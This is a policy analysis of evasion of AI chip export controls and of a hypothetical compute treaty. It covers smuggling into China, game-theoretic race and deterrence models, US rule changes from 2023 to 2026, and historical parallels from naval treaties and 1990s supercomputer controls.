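A state that tried to build a large new cluster under a working treaty would probably be easier to catch than today's smugglers. Selling chips to a company in Malaysia was legal, so American investigators had to work out which of many buyers were lying. Under a treaty, inspectors would track every new chip from the fab, and any large undeclared cluster would be a violation in itself. Foreign intelligence agencies, which have far more money than the Bureau of Industry and Security, would also be looking for such clusters.

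Evasion would be harder to detect if a state hid chips it already had when the treaty started and divided them among small sites, because it would have nothing to buy and little to build, and so would leave few new traces. Chips already smuggled into China would suit this well, because the manufacturers' sales records list the wrong buyer.

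## What an evader gains

People evade chip restrictions for different reasons. A government that breaks a treaty wants better AI than its rivals have, and a smuggler wants to resell chips at a profit. A chip maker not subject to the rules wants to sell to customers who don't want chips that someone else can track or switch off.

### A head start, measured in months

The value of extra compute to a government depends on how fast everyone else is progressing. Suppose, as before, that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from chips and threefold from methods. The delay formula then gives the head start from doubling one's compute as

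ln 2 / ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years, or about 3 months.

Now suppose that a treaty freezes everyone else's compute while methods keep improving threefold a year. The same doubling is worth

ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

The cheat has the same extra chips in both cases, but under the freeze its rivals need longer to make up the difference. Compliance by others therefore makes cheating more valuable. The effect is smaller if methods improve faster:

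| Growth in efficiency per year | Head start from doubling compute, no limits | Head start when everyone else's compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.1 months | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold | 2.4 months | 4.6 months |
| 10-fold | 2.1 months | 3.6 months |

A treaty that also slowed research would make cheating even more valuable. If efficiency grew by only a third a year, doubling compute would match about 2.4 years of efficiency gains. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research so that small hidden clusters stay harmless, but this would also prolong the advantage of anyone who hid a large one.

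An evader could also increase its compute by much more than a factor of two. The draft treaty sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform ten times that many in about four months. If training efficiency tripled each year, this would put the evader about two years ahead of any new model that law-abiding developers could train. But people could still use larger models trained before the treaty. A run of 10²⁵ operations would match an older model trained with 10²⁶ only after methods had become ten times more efficient, which would also take about two years. A small hidden cluster would therefore give its owner little advantage at the start of a treaty, but more as methods improved.

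Export controls on China leave American developers free to grow, so the lower figure of 3 months per doubling applies to smuggling. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute inside China, so they increase the rest by half. If training compute grows by the same proportion, China gains ln 1.5 / ln 15 ≈ 0.15 years, or just under 2 months. If China's total also includes the chips that its companies rent abroad, smuggling adds a little over a quarter, and the gain is about one month. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would more than double the stock inside China, for a gain of over 3 months.

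Two months would be a large part of the four-to-seven-month gap that the UK AI Security Institute measured on cyber tasks. But much of the smuggled stock is probably too scattered for frontier training. Epoch AI cites dealers who sold dozens of chips a month, and one whose customers ordered 200 or 300 at a time. All the smuggled chips together roughly equal what xAI owned at the end of 2025, but xAI can use a large share of its chips on one model, which hundreds of separate buyers cannot do. Still, a company can save its smuggled Nvidia chips for training and run its models on Huawei's.

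### When cheating pays

Let *G* be what a cheat gains if it escapes detection, *L* what it loses if others catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. Cheating pays on average if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

At a 25% chance of detection, the loss must be more than three times the gain to deter a cheat. This assumes that detection wipes out the gain. If inspectors find a cluster only after it has trained a model, the cheat may keep the model. Cheating then pays if *G* > *p* × *L*, and deterrence needs a larger penalty:

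| Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter, if the cheat forfeits its gain | Loss needed to deter, if the cheat keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times the gain | 10 times |
| 25% | 3 times | 4 times |
| 50% | Equal to the gain | 2 times |
| 75% | A third of the gain | 1.3 times |

Smuggling into China belongs in the last column, since the chips usually stay in China even after prosecutors charge the people who shipped them. The Chinese state also has little to lose. U.S. prison sentences and fines fall on the traders, so they can deter smugglers but not China's government.

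Members of a treaty could threaten a government that evades it with sanctions, military strikes or an end to their own restraint. These threats would fail if the government expected its hidden cluster to give it a decisive military advantage, because it could then ignore whatever its rivals did afterward. The other members would have to find the cluster and stop the training run before it finished.

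Epoch AI's 25% detection rate for chip smuggling is a guess at the share of past smuggling that had become public by early 2026. Putting that rate into the formula gives a penalty of three times the gain, but this is not a sound basis for setting a treaty's penalty, because a treaty depends on whether inspectors find a particular cluster in time. The chance of exposure also depends on the number of schemes. If a government ran four independent schemes and each had a 25% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one came to light would be 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%.

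The true rate under a treaty could be higher or lower. Inspectors would have access that American export officials lack. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that the people trying to defeat inspections would work for a well-resourced state, with means that a smuggling company lacks. The paper casts doubt on whether inspectors could then tell what chips were doing from signs such as power use.

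### How a closer race affects safety

A difference of a few months may determine who builds powerful AI first and how carefully they do it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters much more to winning than skipping precautions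 does.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The benefit, ε*se*/µ, equals the cost, ε/*n*, when

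*s* = µ / (*en*)

or 1 if this comes out higher. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety, and a greater role for skill increases it.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to 1, which is just low enough that the runner-up has no reason to take bigger risks to overtake it. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take more risk. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

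| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know nothing about them all choose the same moderate or high level of safety, whereas a leader who sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the last row, the risk is lower if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

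Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that learning about a rival can reduce the danger as well as increase it, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. Chip inspections would tell each government roughly how much compute the other had. If the treaty later collapsed, two closely matched countries would know how close they were, which could increase the danger.

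The model doesn't include chips, but it suggests that smuggling can be dangerous even if the smuggler's country never catches up. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a gap of 0.5 runs a 50% risk of disaster. If the runner-up narrows the gap to 0.4 with smuggled chips, the leader still wins but runs a 60% risk, so the runner-up gains nothing and everyone is in more danger. Supporters of denying chips to a rival can use this argument, since controls that widen the gap lower the leader's risk of disaster in the model. The argument doesn't help them if the leader and runner-up are both American companies.

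In the simplified race that Armstrong and colleagues model, the race happens once, all teams feel the same enmity, only the winner's precautions matter, and the teams can't agree to stop. The model also assumes that a team with maximum enmity considers a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. A government that feared extinction more than defeat would behave differently.

### Whether each side would rather hold back

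People who think a pause is hopeless often argue that if America doesn't build superintelligence, China will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing.

The alternative to a prisoner's dilemma is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag, and goes after a hare only if he expects the other to do so. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that an AI race is a stag hunt once governments take account of the dangers of racing and the benefits of cooperation. The two games differ only in how each side ranks its two best outcomes. In a prisoner's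 dilemma each side most wants to race alone, while in a stag hunt each most wants both to hold back.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates the stag hunt with numbers. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability *q* expects 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so it should hold back if *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

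Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement, since each side needs only moderate confidence in the other's restraint. The confidence required depends on the payoffs they chose. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each country would need to be more than 50% confident. If racing alone were worth 12, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would then have a reason to cheat even if it were completely confident in the other's restraint, so the treaty would depend on penalties.

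The game governments are playing depends on their beliefs about AI risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0. Racing carries a 15% risk of a disaster, which is worth −*C* to both states. A state that sets *C* at 0 thinks a disaster is no worse than losing to its rival.

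For two equally capable states, their formulas give a prisoner's dilemma if *C* is below about 1.6 and a stag hunt between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races. These thresholds move when the assumptions change:

| What both states believe | Prisoner's dilemma if *C* is below | Stag hunt if *C* is between |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything and racing has a 15% risk | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
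| As above, but losing safely is worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 |
| As in the first row, but racing gives half as much of an edge | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 |
| As in the first row, but racing has a 5% risk | 2.9 | 2.9 and 5.2 |

A government in a weaker position is harder to restrain. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides behaved alike. In the model, the leader should pause whatever its rival does once *C* exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the laggard would break an agreement that the leader would keep. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses another model of risky technology races, reaches a more hopeful result for some cases. If hostility between the rivals is moderate, or the laggard is weak, the laggard deploys a risky technology only after catching up with the leader, though evasion could let it catch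 up.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, and cite public polls, the 2023 US executive order on AI and the government institutes that now test advanced models. This is weak evidence about *C*. The polls measure public opinion, the order no longer applies, and a government can pay for testing while still fearing defeat more than disaster. Roussel and colleagues also assume in their model that a pause completely removes the risk of disaster, which favours restraint.

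Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a frightened government could still decide to race. Suppose American leaders estimate a 10% risk of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will choose the 10% risk. A treaty could change their minds by lowering the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, but news of a hidden Chinese cluster would raise it again.

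Repeated dealings can also make restraint more attractive. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that when players interact repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can make the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma more like those of a stag hunt. Regular inspections would create such repeated interactions. But the threat of later retaliation would not deter a government that expected one secret training run to settle the contest.

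Secrecy weakens trust in either game. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument by the economist James Miller that most nations might violate a treaty on artificial general intelligence because it would be so easy to do secretly, even though all would be better off if everyone complied. Miller thought such AI would need far less infrastructure than nuclear weapons. That now looks wrong for frontier training, which needs very large data centres, but it could become true if better methods reduced the hardware needed.

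### What smugglers earn

A smuggler cares about the resale price and the chance of losing the goods. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at up to 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged. In one alleged scheme, about 2,000 chips that cost $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, a broker sold 4,800 chips, which had cost $180 million, for $230 million, a markup of only 28%.

These margins determine what share of shipments the authorities would have to seize to make smuggling unprofitable without any other penalty. A trader who buys a chip for $100 and sells it for $150 gains $50 on a success and loses $100 on a seizure, so he breaks even if officials seize a third of his shipments. If he sells at double the purchase price, he breaks even when they seize half, and with a markup of 28%, when they seize 22%. Transport, bribes and the risk of prison would lower these figures. But officials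 usually discover a scheme after the chips have arrived and the trader has been paid.

Tighter controls can increase the reward for evading them. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. The Financial Times traced $1 billion of smuggled chips to those months, and a single dealer, Gate of the Era, accounted for nearly $400 million of that. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. That is about as much compute as China had received in an average quarter from lawful H20 imports, which had totaled about 220,000 H100-equivalents in a little over a year, or roughly 45,000 every three months.

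The ban was probably not the only cause. Nvidia's much faster B200, the chip Chinese buyers wanted most, was reaching the market at the same time. It had never been legal to export to China, so some buyers would have paid smugglers for it anyway. There is also no matching count for the months before the ban. Epoch AI does report that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted the ban, which supports the idea that buyers had been using them to replace H20s. But China then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether smuggling picked up again.

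A worldwide supply cap would probably push resale prices even higher, because no country would have an unlimited lawful supply of chips to keep prices down. Smugglers would have a harder time finding customers, though. Chinese dealers can advertise openly today, but their sales would be illegal under a treaty that China had signed.

### Chip makers outside the rules

A company can legally sell chips without built-in controls if its own government doesn't require them. It gains if buyers distrust the controls in its competitors' chips, and in 2025 China's government gave buyers a reason to distrust them.

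On 31 July, shortly after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. Within weeks, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, and then not to buy any Nvidia chips, which pushed orders towards Huawei and other domestic makers.

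Nobody has shown how much of that shift came from fear of back doors. Beijing already wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, and its officials were angry at Lutnick's remark about addiction. The H20 was also deliberately weakened. Companies seem to have worried less about back doors than officials did, since Washington later approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for them. The suspicion probably helped officials justify buying Chinese chips more than it changed which chips engineers preferred.

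Suppose a chip would last four years, and a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance at the end of each year that a foreign government will disable it. The buyer can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 ≈ 3.4 years of use, so the risk reduces the chip's value by only about 14%. A competitor's chip with half the performance at the same price would still be a worse deal. At a 50% yearly chance, the buyer could expect only 1.9 years of use, and the weaker chip would be slightly better. Large users have more to fear, because a foreign government could disable all their chips on the same day. An army or a bank might therefore buy weaker chips at a much lower perceived risk than a start-up would.

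Extra demand helps Huawei only as far as it can make more chips or charge more for the ones it has. But Huawei did not have to wait for Congress to act. When the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia, the Chip Security Act was only a bill, and no American law required a location check in any chip.

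## Whether states relax or tighten when controls are evaded

A government that finds others evading its chip rules can relax them in three ways. It can let the evader buy more chips legally, loosen the rules for third countries whose companies resell or rent out chips, or lift limits on domestic developers so that they keep up with a rival that ignores such limits. Selling to the evader or to third countries mostly changes who has the chips, at least while TSMC's most advanced production lines are at full capacity. Lifting limits on domestic developers speeds up frontier AI, which is what supporters of a worldwide slowdown fear most.

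The government could instead tighten the rules, punish the evaders or sabotage what they have built. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects. They would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already gives every major power a reason not to race for dominance.

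Sabotage suits a single huge data centre, which satellites can find, but it would do little about several hundred thousand smuggled chips scattered among Chinese buyers. The saboteur also has to know when a project is about to become dangerous, and two governments may disagree about that until one of them attacks. Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm broke about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them.

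No government is known to have sabotaged an AI data centre to enforce a chip rule. The evidence on the other responses comes mainly from the United States, which has changed its rules often:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Lower performance limits, licences for more countries | Tighter for China and third countries |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licence requirement | Tighter for third countries |
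| April 2025 | H20 restricted | Tighter for China |
| May 2025 | Worldwide requirement dropped | Looser for third countries |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser for China |
| September 2025 | Blacklist extended to subsidiaries | Tighter for blacklisted companies |
| November 2025 | Extension to subsidiaries suspended | Looser for blacklisted companies |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | Looser for China |
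| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries and for data centres that serve Chinese firms | Tighter for third countries and for Chinese firms that rent chips |

### From the worldwide rule to the H20

From early on, US officials treated evasion as a reason to tighten chip controls and foreign competition as a reason to relax them. Chinese buyers were getting chips through other countries and buying Nvidia's redesigned ones, so in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its licence requirements to 43 countries. The same package of rules promised easier licences for some products that faced foreign competition, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

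The worldwide rule of January 2025 went much further. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2025) summarises its purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before most of it would have taken effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. The department did not claim that evasion had made the rule pointless.

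Dropping the rule made evasion easier. According to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop*, the government did not formally replace it until November 2026, and in the meantime data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent the centres' chips. The change also left companies unsure which older rules still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains that the May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad cleared up an ambiguity that dropping the rule had created a year earlier.

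The H20 ban of April 2025 applied to a chip that China was buying legally. Nvidia had designed the chip to fall just below the limits, and DeepSeek used H20s to develop its reasoning model R1, according to a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's *Moolenaar warns against undermining US AI advantage in Nvidia China review* notes that the ban closely followed this report. The timing makes a connection plausible, but the committee has an interest in taking credit. If the report did lead to the ban, the government tightened controls because a legal workaround was too effective.

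Three months later the government let sales of the H20 resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of negotiations with China over rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, objected in a letter of 18 July that the H20 was much better than anything Huawei could make (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). If he was right, Chinese developers could not have made up for the ban by buying equivalent chips made in China.

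The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025) recounts that in August the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying the H20. Jensen Huang concluded that China would not accept deliberately weakened chips and that the United States should offer it more competitive ones. The United States did so four months after the August deal.

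### A rule traded for rare earths

The clearest case of diplomacy overriding enforcement began on 29 September 2025, when the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to any company at least half owned by a listed one. Listed companies had been using new foreign subsidiaries to get around the list. The Sun's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* cites an estimate that the change could affect thousands of subsidiaries. China called the change "extremely egregious" and in October announced sweeping controls on its rare earth exports.

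At a summit in South Korea at the end of October, each side agreed to suspend its new measure for a year, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*. The American suspension (BIS, 2025) took effect on 10 November, six weeks after the rule. It has since been extended to 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025), which also summarises later rules. The trade truce now expires on the same day.

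Blacklisted companies had not stopped using subsidiaries in those six weeks. The government gave up a rule against evasion because China could do economic damage if the rule stayed. The rule covered many goods besides AI chips, so the case is an imperfect test of chip policy. Still, it suggests that a country that supplies something essential can get a control lifted without proving that the control has failed.

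### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. Hours earlier, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled the same chips to China. The federal prosecutor in southern Texas warned that "[t]he country that controls these chips will control AI technology", a statement seven Democratic senators quoted in a letter of protest (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

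There is no good evidence that smuggling persuaded officials to allow the sales, although the timing makes it look as if the government gave up on a ban that smugglers had defeated. Trump said instead that the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so keep American companies ahead, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified its rule by the need to preserve American leadership in AI. Smuggling had shown that Chinese companies badly wanted Nvidia's chips, which made legal sales more attractive to Nvidia.

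Huawei probably mattered more. Bloomberg reported that White House officials had studied CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, along with estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. This is an argument from foreign availability, which American export regulations recognise when a buyer can get a comparable product from outside the United States in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

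Huawei's system only partly met the test of quality, and it did worse on the test of quantity. Four days after the decision, Moolenaar pointed out in a letter that CloudMatrix needed 384 chips to match Nvidia's 72 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). A country short of chips gains little from a system that uses more than five times as many. The forecast of a few million chips was also far above Huawei's output. At the rate it was shipping in late 2025, Huawei would deliver the equivalent of about 690,000 Ascend 910Cs in a year, so it would have to increase production more than fourfold to reach even three million.

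Moolenaar also argued that the 910C was evidence of evasion rather than of Chinese manufacturing. The research firm TechInsights had found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix inside it. TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a company secretly buying for Huawei, which was not supposed to get them. Some of the memory may have been sold legally, since South Korean firms could sell it to China until December 2024.

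If Moolenaar is right, evasion contributed indirectly to the H200 decision. Huawei obtained foreign parts that the controls were meant to deny it and used them to build chips that impressed American officials, who then relaxed the controls because China seemed able to make good chips itself. Moolenaar opposed the decision and had reason to play down Huawei's abilities, but his argument shows why officials should check where a rival's chips come from before treating those chips as proof of foreign availability.

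The bureau made the relaxation official policy in its January rule. It expected only about 100 more licence applications a year, though each could cover tens of thousands of chips. The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. A Chinese developer therefore had a better chance of importing H200s into China than of installing them in its own data centre in Malaysia, even though the United States could more easily cut off the data centre in Malaysia.

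Many in Congress disagreed with the decision. Within a week of the January rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for exports of certain AI chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The White House opposed the bill.

### Licences are not deliveries

Between December 2025 and May 2026, sellers sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, or about 26%. Chinese companies received very few of the approved chips. More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

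Nvidia had hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, but by May it had delivered none. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. In November the House committee published licence records that still marked the large orders as not shipped, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

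China was partly responsible. In August Nvidia told American regulators that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products to customers in China, according to The Korea Times. Beijing had placed similar restrictions on the H20 a year earlier. A government that wants its own chip industry to grow may refuse foreign chips even after export controls are relaxed and even when its companies want them.

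If Chinese companies had received every approved chip, their compute would have grown by nearly a third from ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A Chinese developer whose training compute grew in proportion would have gained a little over a month, by the same formula as before and with effective compute growing 15-fold a year. The gain from the actual deliveries was probably much smaller. The H200 decision was a large change in American policy, but by late 2026 it had had little effect on the balance of compute.

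### The tightening of November 2026

The rule that the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 was meant to stop Chinese companies from evading the controls through data centres in third countries, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. It requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that report their purchases every month. It also makes it harder for an unapproved chip designer to order advanced chips from a foreign fab, which closes a gap that Huawei had used.

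Data centres that already supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule therefore covers chips already abroad, which most export controls cannot do. The department also claimed that some of this renting had always been illegal because the older rule, as the department read it, required a licence if Chinese firms would use more than half of a data centre's compute. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it advised anyone who had broken the rule by reading it more narrowly to report themselves.

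The department threatened third countries as well as companies. It said it would watch for governments that tolerated evasion and might restrict imports from them, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia's trade minister had said a week earlier that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told reporters that his country did not enforce American export controls but did not want smugglers to use it as a conduit, according to The Korea Times.

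The rule was a response to evasion, but officials had known about the Megaspeed and Super Micro allegations for months before they issued it.

The following week the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and said it would refuse them licences by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). This was the usual punishment for companies suspected of evasion. The United States lost little by it, since Nvidia said it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

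The administration was also divided. The Commerce Department administers the controls, but the new rule was written "at the direction of the Department of Treasury and the National Security Council", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly criticised Lutnick's enforcement. A different balance of power among these officials could have delayed or weakened the rule.

The tightening did not reverse the relaxation for China. The Commerce Department kept defending its H200 licences, and that same week Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Such a policy would let the limit rise with technology. If chip performance keeps doubling every two years, the most advanced chips would always be two to three times as fast as those China could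 buy, whereas under a fixed limit the gap would grow every year.

### China's threat to retaliate

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the November rule came out. One strong option was to let its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States resume when the ban's suspension was due to expire later that month. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers need these minor metals. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thought that Beijing should negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team and not use rare earths as leverage, because doing so would destroy the trade truce.

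The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They were friendly in public, and the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls. China's restraint could mean that it expected to win concessions in private, as it had in 2025. This reading would gain support if the United States weakens the rule when the truce comes up for renewal in January. If the rule survives a serious Chinese threat, that would be the first important counterexample.

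The government's share of the revenue is too small to explain much. If each of the 879,868 approved chips cost about $31,000, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025, sales would total about $27 billion. The government's 25% would be just under $7 billion, about a thousandth of its annual spending. The money matters much more to Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump personally. The senators suspected that this access, and Nvidia's donation to Trump's new White House ballroom, had influenced the H200 decision, though nobody has shown that the donation did. *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that Huang told Congress the White House had asked for the donation.

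Diplomacy best explains why the subsidiaries rule was suspended and is a large part of why the H20 ban was lifted. Foreign availability was probably the main official argument for the H200 decision, though the evidence for it was poor. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) describes a growing use of export controls as a tool of foreign policy. A government that uses a control in negotiations can trade it away even if it works well.

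### Battleships: matching a rival

A treaty can also specify in advance how its members may respond to an outsider. In March 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Under Article 4, the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of the earlier Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan, which had walked out of the treaty conference, refused to accept it, and the limit rose.

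Article 25 was a more general escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty built a ship that exceeded the treaty's limits, each member could exceed them too, as far as it thought its security required. A member that wanted to do so first had to notify the others and consult them about keeping its departure from the limits as small as possible.

In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building larger battleships, and Japan declined to answer. The three governments invoked the clause at the end of March, and a protocol of 30 June raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. Japan had already begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937.

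The members relaxed their limit because they suspected Japan of building bigger ships and Japan refused to answer, and they underestimated what Japan was doing. But they made the change together and kept some limits. The clause that allowed the change probably made the treaty easier to sign, because no member risked being held to the limit while a rival built bigger ships.

An escalator clause suited battleships because they took so long to build that other navies had time to respond. The *Yamato*, for example, took four years. A hidden cluster could finish a dangerous training run in weeks, before other countries had agreed on how much to raise their limit. Superintelligence might also be fatal whoever built it, whereas a larger battleship threatened only its owner's enemies. A government that mainly fears falling behind has more reason to want an escalator clause, and would probably insist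 on one.

### Supercomputers: a limit that technology overtook

The American controls on high-performance computers in the 1990s resemble today's chip rules more closely. The government measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required licences above a threshold that depended on the buyer's country. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS in 1996. President Clinton raised it several times, and in January 2001 he announced a threshold of 85,000, a twelvefold increase in five years.

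*Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the government by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, explained when such a threshold works. It has to be above the performance of machines that a country of concern can easily get anyway, and below the performance that important military uses require. The lower bound rises as ordinary computers improve, and if it passes the upper bound, no useful threshold is left.

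Officials argued that foreign and mass-market machines were pushing the lower bound up. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, was not convinced about the foreign machines. Its 1998 report, *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports*, found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, and that Chinese, Russian and Indian machines were well behind. The argument about mass-market machines was stronger. In December 2000, the office reported that controlling individual machines had become ineffective, because a buyer could link together many small computers that needed no licence.

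Evasion led Congress to tighten controls. In 1996 Russian nuclear weapons laboratories obtained American computers without the required licences. Congress responded the following year by requiring exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as Russia and China, but the president continued to raise the thresholds. Congress and the president split again in 2025 and 2026, when Congress called for tighter rules in response to smuggling while the president relaxed them in response to claims about Huawei.

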